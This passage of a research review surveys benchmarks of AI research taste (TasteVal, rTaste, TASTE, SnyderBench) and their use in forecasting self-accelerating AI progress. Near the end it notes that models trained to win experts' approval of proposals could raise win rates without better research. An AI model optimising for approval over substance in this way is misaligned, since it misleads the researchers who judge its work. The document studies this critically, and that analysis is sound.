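The transcripts show some weaknesses that the multiplier does not reflect. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. It also often bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Partly as a result, it seldom abandoned an idea midway and mostly cancelled experiments because of bugs. In their best attempts, the experts cancelled about five experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one.

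Stopping early is part of steering, and the experts did more of it here. Fable 5.1 still had an estimated multiplier of 1.72x, although the interval includes 1. A budget of 40 hours on one processor may be small enough that poor habits do little harm to a model's results. A team on a year-long project could waste months following up a lucky result.

Some of these habits improve when a model has to think longer. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Claude Opus 5.0 wait idly between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Under this rule, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

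Giving the coding to another agent isolates the choice of experiments and, for Claude Opus 4.8 at least, does not seem to make its results noticeably worse. The model had a multiplier of 0.80x when it did its own coding and 0.84x when it directed the Coder.

### From eight tasks to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast how AI might speed up its own development. An early milestone in the model is the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they prefer to estimate this milestone's date from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. Once coding is automated, the pace of progress in the model depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

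In some simulations, improvements in taste are enough to start a runaway process. Better taste speeds up AI research, which produces models with better taste, and each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Whether it happens depends largely on how much taste improves as general capability rises. Jaffe and Sherburn measure general capability in points on Epoch AI'sApabilities scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Daniel Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubled about every 8 points. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the TasteVal figure instead raised the share of 10,000 simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, and moved the median arrival of superintelligent AI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

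Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues, and that taste improves as quickly in large-scale AI research as it does on tasks that fit on one H100. Extending the results from experiments to research taste as a whole also requires assuming that the components TasteVal leaves out, including choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the one it measures. If the omitted components improve more slowly, the results are upper bounds, according to Jaffe and Sherburn.

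A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and skill at choosing problems:

overall taste = √(experimental taste × problem choice)

If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and problem choice does not improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than the 8 points in Kokotajlo's settings, so the substitution would lower the probability of a taste-only singularity instead of raising it. Nobody knows the right weights, and it would be surprising if models did not improve at all at choosing problems. But TasteVal doesn't test problem choice, so the 88% depends on an assumption about how fast models are improving at it.

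The same gap affects another calculation, based on an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could sustain algorithmic progress on its own. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental computing time about 16% more productive per point. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, that gain makes progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it does so only in the upper half of the range. A company would need agents that choose worthwhile problems before it could sensibly run its research without human researchers.

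The forecasters have since changed their views after seeing a different kind of evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given such AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The 51% that Jaffe and Sherburn started from is therefore based on an outdated forecast. An estimate of the speed-up across a whole company is more relevant to how fast AI is progressing than results on eight small tasks, but it combines human and AI decisions and so cannot show who chose the direction.

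### Ranking experiments before running them

A researcher who could predict the results of experiments would run fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the earlier experiments and their scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

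An agent may not need exact predictions, because it only has to know which experiment to run next. In early trials for *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found that language models forecast scores unreliably, so they had models compare candidates instead. They added this step to AIRA-dojo, an agent that keeps a tree of the solutions it has tried. AIRA-dojo normally takes its best solution so far, writes one modified version and runs it. In the new system, it writes 15 modified versions, a language model compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner.

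The simpler version of the preference model takes the candidates' plans and code as input, along with earlier solutions and their scores. The more elaborate version first runs small pilot experiments for up to five minutes, such as training on part of the data. Foster and colleagues tested both versions on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks with fixed metrics, with 24 hours of processor time per run. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent recorded and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark was released.

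| How the agent picks its next candidate | Average score after 24 hours | Time to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 hours |
| By reading the candidates | 0.711 | 14.9 hours |
| By reading and running pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 hours |
| By running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 | Not comparable |

The last row is an upper bound that no real agent could match in the same time, because it counts only the time spent on the winning candidate. Reading alone achieved about 42% of the gain available under this bound, and the pilots raised this to about 70%. The improvement is modest but probably real. A random run with either preference model has about a 59% chance of beating one without it, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%. Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and ranked the candidates, so the gain cannot come from a more capable judge. In one respect,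 this isolates choice better than TasteVal, where the Researcher both invents the experiments and picks among them.

Foster and colleagues also tested the preference models on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs. The better candidate in each pair was the one that led to the highest score, either directly or through later modifications of it. From reading alone, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked it 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 reached 79% with five minutes of pilot experiments and 84% with four hours. Judging a candidate by the results it leads to is closer to choosing a research direction than judging it by its immediate score. The measure is biased, though, because the original agent spent more effort on candidates that scored well early.

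Foster and colleagues describe their method as deciding which research directions deserve computing time, but on AIRS-Bench the directions are alternative programs for raising the same score. The tournament always has a winner, so the agent runs one of the 15 candidates even if all of them are poor. It cannot conclude that the computing time would be better used on another problem.

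## Proposing experiments and predicting which are worth running

When an agent proposes several experiments and runs only one, the result can't show whether it chose well, because nobody knows what the others would have shown. Suppose it proposes five experiments, runs its favourite and gets a valuable result. If all five were equally valuable, the agent is good at proposing experiments but its choice added nothing, and if the one it ranked last was the best, its choice did harm. Similarly, the only way to check a prediction that an experiment will fail is to run the experiment.

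Foster and colleagues had to run all 15 candidates at every step to find out how much a perfect choice would have gained, but their candidates were programs for raising a given score. In rTaste, the agent also chose the question, and Kanke ran every proposal.

### Five experiments from a new paper

Kanke started from seven papers on language processing that first appeared between 3 August and 24 September 2026. Papers this recent have few published follow-ups for an agent to find and repeat. The agent received a paper's text, images of its pages and its code, and could search the literature. It was told to use the paper as inspiration and choose its own questions and methods.

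The six models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on every paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team in which two copies of the model drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts and a fourth chose the final five. This made 84 conditions (7 papers × 6 models × 2 setups). In one condition the model's provider refused the requests, and the other 83 produced five experiments each, or 415 in total.

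Each experiment uses few resources to test whether a direction deserves more work. For each one, the agent writes down a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, a method and a "registered event", which occurs if a particular statistic passes a threshold the agent sets. After committing to all five experiments, the agent states the probability of each event and ranks the experiments by how worthwhile they are to pursue. A fresh copy of the same model, which sees only the paper and the five written proposals, makes its own forecasts and ranking.

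An executor, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then implements each experiment on a single A100 processor in at most 45 minutes, without knowing the experiment's rank or forecast. After the run, Kanke deletes the results and reruns the evaluation on a new machine. Three AI auditors decide whether the experiment followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and rate its research value from 0 to 3. Two AI judges search for earlier work that answers the same question.

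Kanke measured obviousness in two ways. Before the experiments ran, each of the six models read the paper alone and listed ten follow-ups it would propose. After the study, three AI reviewers read the paper and each experiment and estimated how many of ten researchers in the area would have thought of the idea.

### Good experiments, mostly close to the paper

The executors delivered results for 412 of the 415 experiments, and 194 were sound, valuable and new. Reviewers judged that 73 of those 194 were also non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Of the delivered experiments, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. About 44% of all proposals matched an experiment on the lists of obvious follow-ups. One paper presented a method for faster text generation, and its appendix contained an argument that the method is correct. In all eight conditions,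 the four larger models proposed the same check of that argument as their first experiment.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, and they proposed more of these than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on each of the seven papers. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the experiments the two Claude models proposed. A benchmark that rewarded only unusual ideas would therefore rank the models differently from one that rewarded only promising ideas.

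Working as a team added 0.71 sound, valuable and new experiments per five, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero.

### The first choice and the first idea

In 38% of conditions, the agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% expected from a random pick among five. But taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The agent's first choice did better by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment in 47% of conditions.

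This could mean that the agents have taste and use it before the ranking step, by writing down their best idea first. Or it could mean that they write down the easiest idea first and then stick with it. The lists of obvious follow-ups favour the second explanation, since they included 61% of the experiments written first and 35% of those written fifth.

The agents and the auditors may also agree for reasons that have little to do with value. The registered event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices, so the agents favoured experiments that were more likely to come out as planned. The auditors also ranked sound experiments higher when the event occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. An agent could therefore match the auditors fairly often by choosing experiments in which the event was likely to occur. First choices did no better than random picks by the stricter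 standard of being sound, valuable and new.

### Why the share of correct predictions misleads

Scoring an agent by how often its registered events occur is flawed because the agent decides what counts as success. On one paper, agents in four conditions tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three of the agents set their threshold for success at a gap of 5 percentage points, and their results exceeded it. The fourth set its threshold at 8 points, and its result fell short. Event scoring would therefore count three successes and one failure, even though all three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis.

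The same thing happened on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is stricter than requiring only the estimate to pass. Partly for this reason, their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

An experiment that misses its threshold can also be useful. The reviewers found informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold. They found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that met theirs. An agent could meet every threshold by testing only what is already known.

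### What it means to beat a base rate

An agent can set a strict threshold and still forecast well if it gives the event a low probability. The usual measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

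Suppose that 4 out of 10 events occur. A forecaster who knows only this base rate gives every event 40% and scores

(4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24

A second forecaster sorts the experiments into two groups of five, giving 60% to each event in one group and 20% to each in the other. Three events occur in the first group and one in the second, so the score is

(3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.20

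The scores in rTaste are similar. A forecast that used the rate from the other six papers scored 0.240, and the agents scored 0.192. The agents could tell likely events from unlikely ones about as well as the second forecaster, which shows some real knowledge, but not much.

The fresh copies forecast almost as well as the agents. The agents' advantage was 0.006, with an interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse, so searching the literature and reading the code did not measurably improve the forecasts. The average of all six models' forecasts scored 0.179, which was better than the agents' score. Kanke acknowledges that the design may partly explain the agents' small advantage. Each proposal had to be complete enough for a stranger to implement, which left the agent with little private knowledge.

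Brier scores are hard to compare between agents that choose their own events. GPT-6 Astra had the best (lowest) score, 0.120, but only 20% of its events occurred, so forecasting 20% for every event would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251. With hindsight, forecasting 29% for every one of its events would have scored about 0.21, so Luna's forecasts were less accurate than giving every event the same probability.

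A forecaster can score poorly because it is badly calibrated, so that events it calls 60% likely do not occur 60% of the time, or because it fails to give more likely events higher probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separates these two causes. Without special training, models including Claude Opus 5 scored worse on scientific hypotheses than a constant forecast of 50%, even where they ranked the hypotheses well. Training improved both calibration and ranking.

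Calibration matters for taste because an experiment is most useful when its result is uncertain. Human experts seem to know which results are uncertain. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test on experiments in the natural sciences, experts correctly answered about 80% of the questions they considered predictable and about 5% of those they thought only an experiment could settle. The models could not make this distinction. Calibration is not enough to choose experiments, though, because some uncertain results, such as the next coin toss, are not worth knowing.

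### Predicting which idea will work

Finished research provides more outcomes to predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and removed the results. The model had to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included an idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model. With a tool for searching earlier papers, GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right. Training it on 6,000 older pairs raised this to 77%.

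Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs, with five experts per pair. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%), but the sample is too small to show how large the system's advantage was. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgment, and the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, was right 60% of the time. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent about 100 hours each implementing, the system got 21 right, compared with the 16 or 17 expected by chance.

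These accuracies are better than they look, because an answer counts only if the model picks the right idea in both orders. Random guessing would score ½ × ½ = 25%. The untrained model's 51.9% may therefore reflect some knowledge that inconsistent answers obscured.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used the same rule on 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Training raised a small open model's score from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the test did not measure how well the model forecasts later research. On results from 2024 onwards in other fields, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. One trained version scored 67.5% on the test pairs of Wen and colleagues without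 further training, so some of the skill does carry over.

Another way to rule out memory is to use made-up data. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a synthetic dataset and three recipes for training a neural network on it, and asked which would work best. Frontier models chose correctly about 76% of the time. Ten human researchers averaged 51% on a subset of the questions, and the best of them reached 66%. The models were best at judging training settings, such as a learning rate too small for the network to learn much. When the recipes differed only in the network's architecture, the leading models scored 58–61% and the best human scored 65%. The models also made little use of the data. Their accuracy fell to 46–50% when changing only the dataset changed which recipe worked best.

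### How much better, and from what experience

A researcher with limited computing time needs to know how much an idea will help as well as whether it will. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed 288 changes to programs for MLE-bench tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate. It predicted the right direction for 82% of changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, an agent that runs its top-ranked idea gets √R² of the gain available from the best idea, or 70% in this case.

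Large changes were larger than Opus 5.5 predicted, with its predictions rising by only 0.61 units for each extra unit of actual change. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict less extreme values than those that occur, though Bansal and colleagues interpret the pattern as systematic underestimation. With an R² of 0.49, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 0.49 rather than 0.61, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too bold. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

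Models rank proposed experiments much more accurately when they have records of earlier ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used records of more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. Without records, Claude Opus 5's ranking of new experiments had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking. With records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them. This fits Olah's explanation that taste is slow to learn because feedback is scarce, since an agent can read hundreds of results in minutes if someone has recorded them. Laboratories have many records of which changes raised a score, but far fewer of which questions turned out to matter.

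Small differences in accuracy can determine whether predictions help. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that a model picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time, and that an agent using such predictions to decide what to run improved its solutions about six times as fast. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a selector that was right on 56% of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents that used it. Choosing from a longer list is harder than choosing between two. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a full ranking, the model put the best program first only 31% of the time.

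In all of this work, someone else had supplied the goal. Which of two methods for getting past safeguards works better does not depend on whether the problem matters, so a model can predict such results well without being able to tell which problems are worth solving.

### Judging the value of a 45-minute pilot

The agents in rTaste did choose their own questions, but AI models then judged the value of the results. Two of the three auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the agents and served as the executors. When Kanke had another model plant a defect in copies of ten experiments, the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. The auditors agreed moderately on research value, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.69 for each pair (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa of only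 0.09 to 0.32. The two judges of novelty also disagreed often, with one calling 387 proposals distinct from earlier work and the other 298. The figure of 194 good experiments could therefore change noticeably with different judges.

The value ratings also depend more on the evidence than on the question. An experiment earns 2 out of 3 for a meaningful, credible and well-supported finding, and the auditors did not see the original paper. A careful answer to a minor question could earn that rating, so the auditors' scores only partly pass the test of the worthless question. The same task was also not given to human researchers. Most people's first ideas after reading a paper may also extend it, in which case a 5% share of new directions might be normal.

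The 45-minute limit favours questions that small models can answer quickly. The reviewers said which pilots justified a larger study, but Kanke did not run those studies, so nobody knows which directions would have produced useful results. Proposing and running five experiments for a single researcher cost about $15 on average. A laboratory can run all five at that price, so choosing well matters much less than it would if each experiment took months. The agents also knew that every proposal would be run, so they had little reason to rank them carefully.

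Finally, the paper limited what the agent could choose. It fixed the field and suggested nearby questions, and the agent was asked on the proposal form to explain how each experiment followed from the paper. The instructions therefore account for some of the proposals' closeness to the paper. Within those limits, the agent chose the question, the approach and the experiment. It never saw the results, so it could not interpret them, change course or stop.

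## Judging research proposals by expert preference

In rTaste, AI models judged the value of experiments that had already run. Supervisors and funders usually have to choose projects earlier, from a page or two of text, and they rely on people who know the field. Benchmark designers can also use expert judgment, either by showing a model two proposals and counting how often it picks the one experts prefer, or by having the model write proposals and counting how often experts prefer them to human ones. Neither method requires running an experiment, and a worthless question can lower the model's score if the experts recognise it as worthless.

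### Matching the preferences of safety researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) to test how well models judge other people's choices in research on preventing harm from AI systems. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated those projects, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of selection left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

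Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone for about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

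Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, whom that researcher had not spoken to. For proposals that answered the same question, guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
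| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not make the researchers agree more overall, but it made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons were made with strong confidence. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not.

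The benchmark includes pairs of proposals written for different questions, but it keeps only pairs that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The researchers' scores imply more than 10,000 comparisons, of which 166 met these conditions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. This is an estimate because often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct check, agreement was 83%.

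### What the filter removes

Filtering out contested pairs of proposals can raise agreement among researchers without improving their judgment. Suppose researchers compare 100 pairs. In 40 pairs one proposal is plainly better, and researchers agree 90% of the time. In the other 60, which are contested, they agree 50% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. If the designers drop the contested pairs, agreement rises to 90%.

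Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter, because a model's failure to match a nearly random label shows nothing about the model. But the filter changes what the benchmark measures. Of the 50 proposals that remain, 42 had scores of 3 or below from the researcher who supplied the label, and a 3 means roughly the level of a trainee. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can tell a passable idea from a poor one. The head of a research group more often has to choose between several good proposals, or decide whether to back one that colleagues think is a mistake. The filter removes most choices like these.

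The labels also come mostly from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92, so a model's score mostly reflects how well it matches their confident opinions. Other researchers tend to share those opinions, though. The outside scores gave a majority on 79 pairs, and that majority supported the label on 63 of them.

### Models' scores on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the 19 models, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest, at 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so only Fable 5 did better than guessing, and only narrowly, and the order of the other models means little. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think. These scores come from asking models to predict a particular researcher's preference. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own opinion instead.

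The gap between 60% and 77% does not show that an individual researcher has better judgment than Fable 5, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not. Before discussion and without filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time.

Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 31% of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that only the quality of the idea should count, but models often based their choice on which proposal answered the question better. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, Fable 5 rose to 47% on these same-question pairs, and five leading models gained 17 points on average. The sample is small, but the error matters for choosing research directions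 because a model that treats the question it receives as the goal will tend to underrate proposals that stray from it, even when they are more valuable.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also generated 40 proposals with a different system and picked the two they liked best. They submitted these to the meeting that chose projects for the Anthropic fellowship, without saying where they came from. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to show much, and people picked them from the 40, but ranking 37th against proposals from working safety researchers suggests that models could already write a respectable proposal a year ago.

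### Competing with a leading political scientist

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) ran a larger competition of this kind and scored the question separately from the method. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a political economist who was Hall's doctoral adviser. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then made 15 attempts. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

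Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and, assuming nobody yet knew the answer, which study would teach more about an important question.

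GPT-4's research designs beat those in Snyder's papers 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new models won more often than they lost. These models instead looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who is affected. In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons.

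Most models lost to Snyder's papers on the value of the question. 杨 reports that no model from before 2026 won more than half of its comparisons, and neither did any OpenAI model from any year. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly did better than the papers.

The choice of comparison papers explains part of this difference. Snyder's highly cited papers contain the best questions from a long career, since they are the ones other political scientists found worth following up. An ordinary political scientist with 15 attempts might lose to them too. The designs are easier to beat because many of the papers are decades old and methods have advanced since. But every model was compared with the same papers, so the choice of papers cannot explain why newer models improved so much more on design than on questions.

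### When graders disagree

Hall and Myers also found that their human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. This affects how to read the win rates. Let q be the share of comparisons in which the model really has the better question, and a the chance that a grader recognises the better one. Then

observed win rate = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

Poor grading makes models look closer in quality to their human competitors. Suppose a model has the better research question in only 20% of comparisons. It wins 26% of them if graders are right 90% of the time, and 44% if graders are right 60% of the time. If graders guess, it wins 50%, regardless of how good its questions are. Baig and colleagues had this problem when they compared AI proposals with paraphrased human ones. The AI proposals won about half the time, but the graders also agreed with one another only about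 half the time, so the result was not evidence that the proposals were equally good.

Most models in SnyderBench lost on questions, which would be unlikely if every grader had been guessing. Some graders must therefore share a preference, but they may be the AI graders, which could agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the questions' value.

Hall and Myers raise the more radical possibility that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like theirs, in which case an AI would have no target to aim at.

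1. A test of how well an agent chooses questions needs a standard that makes one question better than another.
2. Before anyone has pursued the questions, the only available standard is the judgment of experts.
3. Experts do not consistently agree about which questions are better.
4. Where experts do not agree, there is no fact about which question is better.
5. Such a test therefore has nothing to measure, and it cannot show that an agent chooses questions better or worse than a person does.

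The weakest step in the argument is the inference from expert disagreement to there being no fact about which question is better, because the disagreement may be noise around a real difference in value. If two experts each pick the better question 60% of the time, independently of each other, they agree in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. That is barely more than the 50% expected from guessing, yet the majority verdict of 25 such experts would be right about 85% of the time. By the same formula, the 53% agreement in TASTE before discussion would result if each researcher were right about 62% of the time. Low agreement between pairs of graders is therefore compatible with a real difference in value, which a benchmark designer could find by recruiting more graders.

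The reasons for disagreement in TASTE partly support this reply. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. About a third came from misreading, unclear text or not knowing about earlier work, which more time would often correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, which doing the research could settle. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Only this last group looks like disagreement that no fact could settle, and even there one set of weights may serve a field better than another. Svege's *Why do reviewers disagree?* found similar evidence in human grant review, where reviewers' stable tendencies accounted for only 3.1% of the variation.

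Pooling opinions helps only if the experts' mistakes are independent. If they all overrate fashionable topics, a larger panel will be more confident but no more accurate. The five-expert panels that Wen and colleagues recruited did no better than chance at predicting which of two ideas would work, even though that question had a right answer. This is another reason not to infer from experts' disagreement that a question has no right answer.

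Hall and Myers also suggest that a research question could be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a person made it. On this view, political scientists care about a question partly because a colleague chose to spend years on it, and an AI could not supply that however good its questions were. SnyderBench cannot test this well because the graders did not know who had written what. A direct test would show graders the same question under a human name and under a model's name. A higher rating under the human name would show how researchers assign credit, but who thought of the question would not change how informative a study's findings were.

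Expert judgment need not be the only standard, because a question that divides experts today may look clearly good or bad once somebody has worked on it. Carrying out proposals takes far more effort than collecting ratings, but one research group has done it for a set of ideas that experts had already rated.

### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected the original ratings for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A model rewrote both sets of ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source.

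The 298 reviews covered human ideas, the agent's own top choices, and AI ideas that a person had picked. The agent's top choices averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The AI ideas also seemed somewhat more exciting, but their overall scores were about the same as those of the human ideas (4.85 and 4.68). Most of the human ideas were not their authors' best, since most authors had come up with them on the spot and, on average, placed them at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

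Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (r = 0.85) and only weakly with their feasibility scores (r = 0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% for complete papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Reviewers of complete papers can see results, which probably explains much of the difference.

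In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. They assigned each researcher a random idea within a preferred topic, for a total of 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

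| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores, and these differences are statistically significant. The human ideas' final lead is not significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but not that they were worse.

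Careless execution does not seem to be the reason. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, although the researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, against 113). Six AI ideas lost an ambitious part of their plan, such as having native speakers rate the output, because it would have cost too much, but leaving these six out did not change the result. The main change was in what reviewers could see. Before execution, they often assumed a method would work and said it would be exciting if it did. Afterwards, they saw that it barely improved on a simple alternative or needed too much computing time.

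The way the agent chose its ideas may have made the fall larger. It generated thousands of ideas and kept those whose written descriptions it ranked highest, whereas each person submitted one. Selecting from a large pool in this way favours ideas that sound better than they are. Training a model to win experts' approval for its proposals would also favour such ideas, and could raise the model's win rate without improving the research that followed.

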